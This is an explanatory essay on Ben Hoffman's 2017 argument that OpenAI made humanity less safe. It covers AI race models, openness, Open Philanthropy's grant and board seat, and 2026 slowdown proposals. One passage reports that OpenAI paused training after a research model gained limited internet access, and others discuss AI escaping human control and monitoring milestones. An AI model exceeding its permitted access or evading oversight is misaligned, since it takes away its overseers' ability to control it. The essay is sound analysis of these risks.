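# Ben Hoffman's 2017 critique "OpenAI makes humanity less safe"

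## What did Hoffman argue in 2017, and what was he responding to?

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman published the essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on his personal blog, Compass Rose, and on LessWrong, a forum where many of the people most worried about advanced AI discuss the subject. He argued that OpenAI, a research laboratory whose founders partly shared that worry, was adding to the danger. He also criticised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that had just recommended $30 million for OpenAI and gained a seat on its board. The essay drew 48 comments on the blog, the earliest dated 3 April, and writers elsewhere were still linking to it in March 2024.

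In the last part of his series *GiveWell*, Hoffman disclosed that he had worked for a year at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy, the GiveWell offshoot that funded OpenAI. He had left on good terms and still had friends there. Both organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Hoffman had also once been a housemate of Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's alignment researchers.

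### DeepMind, OpenAI and the alignment groups

A superintelligence would be an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had warned for years that people might learn to build one before they learned to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Making AI pursue those goals is called alignment, which Hoffman also calls value alignment or AI safety. Capabilities research, which he calls "capacity" research, makes AI systems more powerful. By this reasoning, anything that speeds up capabilities without speeding up alignment does harm in principle.

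In 2017, only a few small organisations worked on alignment as a long-run problem. Hoffman names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford. MIRI's research looked little like ordinary machine learning. Sarah Constantin, who commented on the essay, recalled that people there used to think mostly about game theory and decision theory. They imagined an agent that could do whatever it wanted, ignored how anyone would build it, and asked what incentives would make it choose to do desirable things.

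The leading organization in AI capabilities research was DeepMind, a for-profit London laboratory that Google had bought. It worked on deep learning, in which engineers train a network on data instead of writing out a solution by hand. Hoffman thought DeepMind was the existing effort most likely to produce superhuman intelligence, though some commenters told him he overrated it.

OpenAI (2015) announced its launch on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit with no need to earn a financial return, and with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

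On launch day, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text of that announcement, in which OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". The difference matters a little for judging Hoffman, who describes OpenAI's main strategy as doing cutting-edge capabilities research and publishing it to ensure wide access, but does not mention that the founders had attached a condition about safety.

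Musk gave a reason for starting another laboratory when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against Altman. He described a field in which Google had the money, computing power and skilled people, with "no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk has a stake in how this history is told because he is suing his co-founder, but his account fits a 2017 comment on Hoffman's essay in which Christiano took Musk's starting point to be distrust of Google and DeepMind.

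Hoffman's account of the founding is more of a fable. In it, good people warn of a danger. Other good people, who have money but no technical expertise, listen and pay trusted parties to deal with it, and the money makes the problem worse. Musk changes his mind during a conversation at his rocket factory with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Musk says that a colony on Mars would be a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replies that the AI would follow. Hassabis later gave Walter Isaacson a somewhat different account of the visit, in *The Control Key* (2023). In that version, the two had met at a conference in 2012, and Musk gave the dangers of a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation as his reason for going to Mars.

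A reader of the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* pointed out a larger gap, which is that Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind, before Google bought it. In Hoffman's fable, the man hears of the danger and then throws money at it, but Musk had already put money into the laboratory that alarmed him. The correction doesn't affect the logic of Hoffman's argument, which concerns what OpenAI's existence does, not how Musk came to want it.

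### If the laboratories were on the path to superintelligence

The essay opens by claiming that if people can do anything now about the risks of superintelligence, then OpenAI makes humanity less safe. Someone who thinks nothing done now can affect those risks has no reason to disagree. Hoffman was addressing the donors and researchers who already acted as though early work could help, and telling them that, by their own beliefs, they had backed the wrong thing.

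He then splits the question in two, because nobody knows which research will lead to general intelligence. Some work, such as applying known techniques to a new field, clearly won't. DeepMind's and OpenAI's more general work might, or their methods might stop producing progress long before that.

If it does lead there, Hoffman mainly fears a race, in which developers cut safety work because a rival may finish first. How bad a race would be depends on the speed of what he calls takeoff. If AI improves gradually, even past the human level, people may have plenty of time to correct their mistakes. In a fast takeoff, an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself faster than anyone can follow, so the first attempt has to be right. Hoffman links to Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, which drew the same distinction on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex in 2015, six days after OpenAI's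 launch. If progress is slow, Alexander wrote, the world will probably end up with many AIs of roughly equal power, which people can adjust until they cooperate. The worry is then who controls them, and OpenAI's model makes the most sense. In a "hard takeoff", his term for the fast kind, people can't count on that balance of power or on having time to make adjustments.

Suppose two teams are close to a fast takeoff. Alignment is hard and capability is probably easier, so a team in a hurry may get the capability right and the safety slightly wrong, which Hoffman thinks could be enough to kill everyone. The first team fears that the second will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety steps to get there sooner. The second team, which trusts itself more than its rival, sees the first hurrying, concludes that the first may destroy the world, and rushes out its own AI without making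 sure it is safe, though it probably is. This can happen even if neither team is malicious or unusually careless, because most teams trust themselves more than their rivals.

Hoffman measures OpenAI's effect against a world in which DeepMind stays far ahead. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could slow down and check its work if it came close to something really dangerous. A credible competitor takes away that slack, and Hoffman insists that the resulting race makes DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was to begin with. Musk saw the same lead but thought the hazard was the lack of a counterweight to DeepMind, whereas Hoffman thought the lead was the one thing that might have given DeepMind more time.

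Hoffman argued that OpenAI's openness, its policy of publishing results for anyone to use, made matters even worse. DeepMind and OpenAI had at least put some resources into safety, but published capabilities research would also help unknown people and organisations become close competitors, and some of them might care much less about safety.

### If they were not

Hoffman devoted more of the essay to the race, but he thought it more likely that the two laboratories were mostly not working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI does harm by presenting short-term capabilities work as a way to reach safe superintelligence, which draws resources away from groups that work on alignment directly.

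Open Philanthropy (2017) had recommended $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was joining OpenAI's board. By Hoffman's estimate, this was more than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. He suspected that long-run alignment groups would find it harder to raise funds as a result. He cared at least as much about attention. Open Philanthropy hoped Karnofsky would be a good influence at OpenAI, which it did not think was short of money, but his work there would leave him less time for the rest of the field. Hoffman also worried about talent. He expected OpenAI to dominate the public image of AI safety, so newcomers would encounter it first and have more trouble finding the people who worked on the long-run problems.

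The complaint depends on the two kinds of work being different. Replying to Christiano in the comments a few days later, Hoffman put the chance above 50% that MIRI was right that human-level AI would need a qualitatively different kind of safety work. If so, he wrote, the danger was that people would "work on the easier problem and call it the harder one".

### The qualifications and the puzzle

Hoffman hedged more than his title suggests. He wrote that even well-informed people should be very uncertain about AI, and that he would not be surprised if his opinion changed a lot after publication. He posted the critique because he thought working it out should happen in public.

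Hoffman's objection was to calling OpenAI's work AI safety. He said OpenAI seemed to be doing "genuinely good capacity research", and that it was better to share this research than not, as long as it was not dangerously close to superintelligence. It could make the world richer and spread the gains widely. In the comments he repeated that creating and sharing weak AI was "probably really good". He also said many of the staff seemed sincerely concerned about safety, and he called Christiano one of the most careful thinkers he knew on the subject.

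Hoffman could not see how the two activities made sense together in one organisation. He had talked to many people in the AI risk community, who had often tried to construct the best case for OpenAI. He reported that none of them would say they personally believed OpenAI "as conceived" had been a good idea.

That report is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Hoffman gives no numbers or names and was asking within a circle that already took alignment seriously. Defenders replied in the comments almost at once. Andrew Schreiber called OpenAI "a massive boon" on 3 April, and Christiano wrote a long defence of its effects the next day. But Christiano also said he would have preferred OpenAI to communicate differently about openness, so he partly agreed with Hoffman about the founding idea. Another commenter objected that OpenAI had already moved away from that idea and was open in name only.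 Hoffman replied that if OpenAI's public promises were harmful when taken literally, people should say so, whatever its staff privately intended.

Hoffman ends the essay with a puzzle he doesn't solve. In his view, good people tried to spend money on an important problem and ended up funding the thing most likely to make it worse. He says only that anyone who wants to use money to better the world should try to understand how this happened.

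### The companion essays

Hoffman came closer to an explanation in other essays about effective altruism. The longest, *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017), begins with a three-year-old who earns stickers for good behaviour and one morning covers the whole chart with them. Hoffman argued that the movement had similarly started to give itself credit. GiveWell predicted how much good a charity would do, but it measured its own success by visits to its website and the money donors moved on its advice, both of which reflected how much people trusted it. For example, GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, a charity that helped with immunisation logistics in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000. Hoffman found that GiveWell still counted the money sent there as part of its impact, even after it came to doubt its original conclusion.

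Hoffman argued that trust had grown at each stage without a check on what the previous stage had achieved. GiveWell first chose among existing charities. Then Open Philanthropy helped design new programmes. With the OpenAI grant it was buying control, which implies better judgement than the people already in charge. Still, Hoffman thought the grant might be a small improvement on the previous situation. He agreed with Open Philanthropy that openness suits weak AI, while anyone building strong AI should join the other teams in a single closed effort.

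In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Hoffman asked what OpenAI had gained from the deal. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3% of OpenAI's eventual $1 billion endowment, so he reasoned that OpenAI's real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A commenter objected that the $1 billion was a pledge, and that the grant might be a much larger share of the money OpenAI already had. Later figures support the commenter. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026) reported that Musk, the nonprofit's main funder, gave about $38 million in total.

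Later readers have sometimes summed up Hoffman's case as "insider capture", the idea that people who join an organisation to steer it end up serving it. The 2017 post never uses the phrase, but Hoffman came close to the idea elsewhere. In the comments, he said that "winks by insiders" were worth little compared with institutional incentives and public coordination. In *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, he suspected that "joining the bad guys" to restrain them must often be a mistake, though he then named Oskar Schindler among the heroes who made him hesitate.

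## Did OpenAI's founding and openness make an AI race more likely?

Hoffman's two claims about racing are independent. A strong second laboratory could take away the leader's slack without publishing anything, and published research could create more rivals even if the publisher didn't want to win.

### How much safety a lead can buy

The claim about slack has a mathematical version that predates OpenAI, which Hoffman doesn't cite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

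Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by going slightly below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to the rival. If the rival holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. Holding back is at least as good when

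s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e, or full safety if D/e is above 1. If it chose a higher level, the rival would gain by rushing to overtake it.

If enmity (e) is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a stronger competitor cuts the lead to 0.3, safety halves to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. This is Hoffman's fear about DeepMind. But if enmity also halves, to 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 again. The rival's expected payoff would be 0.3 from overtaking and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting the leader win, so it has no reason to rush.

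Hoffman's argument is about the lead, D, while Christiano's reply was in effect that a new laboratory might shorten the lead but also reduce enmity, e, by making competitors trust each other more. The formula doesn't show which effect was larger. It also leaves out differences in enmity between teams and any disaster that isn't an accident, whereas Musk also feared a working AI owned by Google. In the model, that fear is a form of enmity, so the more OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, the less safety any given lead could provide.

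### Publishing the research

Hoffman took much of his case against openness from Scott Alexander's 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to win. If they were otherwise equal, Dr. Amoral would win because testing takes time. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the work and skip the testing, so "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace.

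Alexander quoted the founders' answer, from an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at OpenAI's launch. Altman said anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor, much as a mostly decent population does, and thought one vastly more powerful AI was the greater danger. Alexander considered the kinds of monopoly the founders might have had in mind and found none as bad as extinction. He also wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw careless teams already rushing ahead, which would mean the race came before OpenAI.

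The other work Hoffman linked to on this point, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, reaches more mixed conclusions. It argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. If making a finished AI safe takes another six months, a team that stops to do this in a tight race may lose the lead to someone less careful. A team may also lose the lead if its safety method makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Bostrom was also sceptical of Altman's idea of having many AIs, because systems built from the same published code could all share the same flaw.

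On the other side, Bostrom thought openness would make it harder for a small group to capture the benefits of advanced AI, and that sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good. He expected more openness to have little immediate effect because much research was already public. Not everyone who worried about AI safety agreed with Alexander. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community as well as outside it.

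### The replies in 2017

One commenter on Hoffman's essay wrote that its premise of a two-party race between DeepMind and OpenAI made almost no sense, because Google Brain and Facebook's lab FAIR were at least as serious, and probably Microsoft and Baidu too. All four were older than OpenAI. Hoffman conceded that DeepMind might not be "that especially big a deal" and that he might have been misled, though he noted that Open Philanthropy seemed to have the same impression.

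That concession seriously weakens the argument, because a leader with four strong rivals has little slack to lose. In another version of the race model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real state of AI research. Each team then chooses safety of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. Below that maximum, a third team joining two others cuts safety by a third, while a sixth team joining five cuts it by only a sixth. A smaller fall in enmity is therefore enough to offset the sixth team's effect.

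Christiano made a similar point without the algebra. He agreed that N + 1 groups are harder to coordinate than N, but thought Hoffman had greatly overstated the effect, and found it nearly as plausible that a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer would improve coordination. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were in Musk's place and believed Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would stay out because another player makes things worse, all else equal. Christiano suspected that the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well.

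Hoffman's reply didn't address the question about Musk. He said that if OpenAI was only one laboratory among many, its main effect was to absorb unjustified excitement, which would slow safety work more than it slowed AI work in general. This is his argument about distraction, which doesn't depend on there being a race.

On openness, Christiano thought a monopoly on AI had always been unlikely. He expected computing hardware and skilled researchers to matter far more to future competitors than access to research results from 2017. He thought openness might also make competitors more cooperative if they practised it, but he accepted that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem. Hoffman answered that OpenAI should first persuade Musk that its safety plan wasn't just AI for everybody. Christiano replied that Musk thought wide access would prevent some bad outcomes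 but didn't expect it to solve alignment.

Andrew Schreiber agreed that a race was coming but attributed it mostly to DeepMind. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals. Go matters far more in Chinese, Japanese and Korean culture than chess does in the West, and Schreiber did not expect those countries' scientists and officials to accept a second humiliation. Another commenter added that AlphaGo had been cited directly in a Korean AI investment. These remarks weaken Hoffman's counterfactual baseline, in which DeepMind stays comfortably ahead and nobody is in a hurry, because DeepMind was advertising its lead and other countries had noticed.

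The same commenter pointed out that two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had said they would not release dangerous work, despite what Musk said about giving AI to everyone. The commenter called this nuance, but Hoffman called it "strategic ambiguity." He argued that because OpenAI's promises contradicted each other, outsiders should trust none of them and should treat the laboratory as an attempt to own the "Good Guys AI" brand.

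In June 2017 a reader writing as Aceso Under Glass, a friend of the OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei, answered the claim about racing with a link to safety research that OpenAI had just done with DeepMind. The two laboratories had trained AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred. This was real cooperation between the supposed racers, though neither was then close to anything dangerous. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, a commercial product.

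### What the founders wrote to each other

Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. The verdict in May 2026 was that Musk had brought his claims too late, which left their merits undecided, but the emails are still useful evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles the court documents and OpenAI's own releases, begins with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that they almost definitely could not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

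So the founders did set out to race the leader, DeepMind, and they distrusted it intensely. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and complained of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model's terms, e was high on OpenAI's side from the start, which counts against Christiano's hope that the newcomer would lower it.

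The emails about openness reflect better on OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a message from someone whose name is redacted in the court documents. The sender linked to Alexander's post and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Sutskever summarised Alexander's argument correctly and largely accepted it. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

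Even before the launch, in an email OpenAI has since published, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. So fifteen months before Hoffman's essay, the founders had privately agreed not to carry out in full the policy he attacked. Hoffman was still right about the ambiguity, because Altman had promised Levy that everything would be available to everyone only weeks before Sutskever's email. Brockman was more candid in March 2016, when he drafted an answer for Wired saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

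The founders also didn't see OpenAI as the close competitor that Hoffman described. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and FAIR had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. If Sutskever and Musk were right, OpenAI can't have reduced Google's slack much in 2017, though we can't infer from this what DeepMind believed.

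Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, raised a possibility that Hoffman had missed. In January 2018 he told Musk that a laboratory too poor to compete might make things worse by doing open research, because Google could copy any advance and immediately apply it at a larger scale. This was already happening to some extent. Sutskever had reported in July 2017 that DeepMind was using one of OpenAI's algorithms. Publishing can therefore widen the leader's lead, but it can also help those further behind, which worried the founders too. When China announced its AI ambitions in July 2017, Musk wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course.

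### The Charter and the end of openness

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that addressed both of Hoffman's claims. OpenAI wrote that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model, a team that keeps such a promise has an enmity near zero, so the leader can take full safety precautions even with a tiny lead.

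But OpenAI itself would judge which projects were value-aligned and how close they were to building AGI, and its founders had doubted whether DeepMind was value-aligned. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. A laboratory that plans to stay at the front until a trustworthy one overtakes it puts pressure on the leader in the meantime.

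Altman published new principles for OpenAI in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that they no longer mentioned stepping aside, although OpenAI left the old Charter on its website with the promise intact. Altman (2026) instead writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This commitment is weaker because it depends on those governments and projects.

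OpenAI also predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and it did publish less. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse, and released it in stages over the rest of the year. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a service. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition as well as safety. Altman now calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to its policy of releasing stronger systems step by step.

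OpenAI's own openness therefore had only a few years to produce the effect Hoffman claimed. Other laboratories published at least as much during that time. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind every GPT model, in a paper published two months after Hoffman's essay.

### ChatGPT and the models anyone can download

The claim about the leader's slack looked weak in 2017 and much stronger after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely. That December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January, it reported that the company planned to speed up its safety and fairness reviews and reconsider how much risk it would accept in releasing AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April.

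Google, a leader with time to spare, saw a credible competitor and hurried, which is close to what Hoffman described. The caution it gave up was about releasing a chatbot, which is far less serious than skipping the last safety check on a superintelligence, but the mechanism is the same. What would have happened without OpenAI is less clear. The transformer was public and several companies were building large language models, so another one might have made Google hurry a year or two later. The evidence supports saying that OpenAI caused this stage of the race to start when it did, but not that it would never have started otherwise.

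Someone like Alexander's Dr. Amoral can also now download a powerful AI, because developers of open-weight models let anyone copy and adapt the trained parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that these developers' safety practices differ greatly and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. Hoffman was right to expect unknown organisations to become close competitors. But most of these models appeared after OpenAI had stopped publishing its best work, and their makers needed the hardware and skilled researchers that Christiano had said would matter most.

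### Can the laboratories agree to slow down?

By late 2026 OpenAI itself was making Hoffman's argument about races. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown. Ana Maria Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) noted that the company reported that same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Pachocki worries most about an AI arms race, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). He believes the laboratories genuinely want to slow down, but any company that does so alone risks handing control to those that continue.

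OpenAI did stop alone for a short time. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and Brockman later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". So a leading laboratory in a tight race still had at least enough slack to pause for eleven days after an alarming incident, though Bostrom's example called for six months.

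Pachocki proposed using perplexity as a common measure for a longer slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the later stages of training, and a lower score is better. Under his plan, laboratories would not pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November Altman and Brockman asked all the leading laboratories to accept limits of this kind. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

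Anthropic, a rival laboratory, replied within days. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures, which is more than rivals in a race usually tell each other, but he doubted the measure. The Rupture Brief reports that the scores can't be compared because each company tests its models on its own private code. A limit on this stage of training would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good outputs, so a laboratory could keep to the limit and go on racing. Kaplan noted that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same score for predicting text, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

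These exchanges support Christiano's view that well-intentioned competitors can talk to each other, but by 7 December they had not produced an agreed limit. In the race model, sharing scores without such a limit can increase the risk. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 face a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability, and 67% if everybody knows everyone's, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. An agreement that each side could trust the other to keep would change the result. Kaplan suggested in the post that outside evaluators be placed inside the laboratories, while OpenAI named no outside body in its essays to check compliance.

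## What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million and board seat achieve?

The grant that Hoffman criticised was a precursor to Kaplan's idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Open Philanthropy expected Karnofsky and one other director to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work from its board.

### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, although it also considered general support for OpenAI "likely beneficial on its own". OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with the larger proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would encourage alignment research if there was promising work to do, and argue for high-quality basic research and close study of the policy problems AI might bring.

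Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people, so it explained its reasons. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought its work on AI would matter most if AI transformed the world within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that only tried to reduce risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred to be able to react to many possible futures rather than bet on one line of research.

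The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right, and it was far from obvious in 2017. But a board seat at an important laboratory is only useful if its holder can change what the laboratory does. Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference and whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing AI risk. It does not appear to have published the findings, so outsiders have to rely on tax filings, court testimony and remarks by the people involved.

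### Three per cent of a pledge, a third of a year's spending

Hoffman based his suspicion that OpenAI really wanted an endorsement on the grant being only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. The grant looks much larger when compared with the nonprofit's actual spending and donations, as reported in the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The nonprofit spent $28.7 million in 2017, so one instalment of $10 million would have covered 35% of the year's expenses. In 2018 spending rose to $51.5 million, and the same instalment would have covered 19%. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, its grant was about 23% of that. OpenAI also had little in reserve. It ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million, so without the $10 million, and with nothing else changed, its liabilities would have exceeded its assets by $2.9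 million.

Altman's testimony at the 2026 trial fits these figures. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped in 2017, which left OpenAI running "on a shoestring", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million the next year and got just under half. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was among the main donors. Altman told the court that the roughly $50 million was not nearly enough, The Mendocino Voice reported. He had an interest in saying so, because he justified setting up a for-profit company by citing a shortage of donations, but the 2018 filing confirms the amount.

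So the inference fails, because it depends on the money being trivial. But Hoffman told a commenter that if the grant was large compared with OpenAI's actual funds, his original objection applied, because Open Philanthropy would have substantially enlarged an organisation whose mission increased the risk from AI. He therefore objected to the grant whether or not it made OpenAI materially bigger.

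Moskovitz later disputed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the money had sped anything up. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", a safe claim because OpenAI had already existed for more than a year. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he also claimed that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company before 2019. Other donors might also have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed things down.

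Another forum user objected that frontier research is a gamble. Each expensive experiment has a small chance of producing an impressive model, so more money pays for more attempts before a laboratory has to persuade investors. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen it raise round after round on a good story and modest milestones. He added that in theory OpenAI could have drawn on its other donors' pledges. Altman's testimony counts against that last point, because Musk had stopped paying and the 2018 appeal fell short. But it supports Moskovitz's main guess, since OpenAI did turn to investors when donations ran short. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, $30 million would have lasted about seven months, a rough estimate of how much time the grant could have added.

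### Was OpenAI buying an endorsement?

Moskovitz also did not remember the board seat being sold. He wrote that young companies normally give seats to their major backers, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to an open invitation than a deal. His account agrees with Open Philanthropy's statement that it had itself proposed the arrangement.

Elizabeth, the friend of Dario Amodei who wrote as Aceso Under Glass, offered innocent explanations in 2017. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for nothing, but pretended to charge so that it could more easily refuse other organisations. Open Philanthropy might have wanted to fund a secret project, or had $30 million to spend on AI and nobody else who could absorb it. She said she had made these up to show that the facts fitted more than one story. She also asked for evidence that OpenAI, with its famous founders and its pick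 of researchers, needed anyone to make it respectable. Her main complaint was that Hoffman treated the grant entirely as a social manoeuvre and assumed without evidence that supporting one group devalues the others.

Hoffman replied that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy had given. If it had only wanted to spend $30 million, he said, its statement that the case rested on partnership was false. He accepted that social reality isn't everything, and said he would have seen no hidden downside if OpenAI had just asked Karnofsky for advice. But he argued that when a donor gets a board seat, the grant is a transaction, and the donor's visible support is part of what the recipient gets.

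A commenter, Alyssa, could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman said he worried that people arriving a year later would see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and its critics, with none of the critics speaking up, and mistake this for a consensus.

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that Open Philanthropy had limited its 2016 grant to MIRI to $500,000 partly because a larger one might have signalled a stronger endorsement than it intended. A few months after that decision, it gave OpenAI sixty times as much. Open Philanthropy may not have meant the OpenAI grant as an endorsement, but by its own reasoning people were likely to read it as one.

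### Money, attention and talent

The same page has evidence on Hoffman's prediction that groups working on long-run alignment would find it harder to raise money. In October 2017, six months after his essay, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, but an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results, on how to reason about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy also worried less about what a large grant would signal, because it had made more grants in the field. It gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI might have received even more without the OpenAI grant, but the shortage Hoffman feared did not come from Open Philanthropy.

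The effect on talent is harder to measure. Several commenters on Hoffman's essay thought OpenAI would attract people to safety work, because machine learning researchers listen to those who advance the field. Jeffrey Ladish argued that MIRI and FHI could never have that kind of credibility. Hoffman answered that this would help only if some of those researchers did safety research, rather than just learning to treat "safety" as a prestigious word. He also thought OpenAI was diluting the idea of safety by implying that wide access to AI was itself a safety measure.

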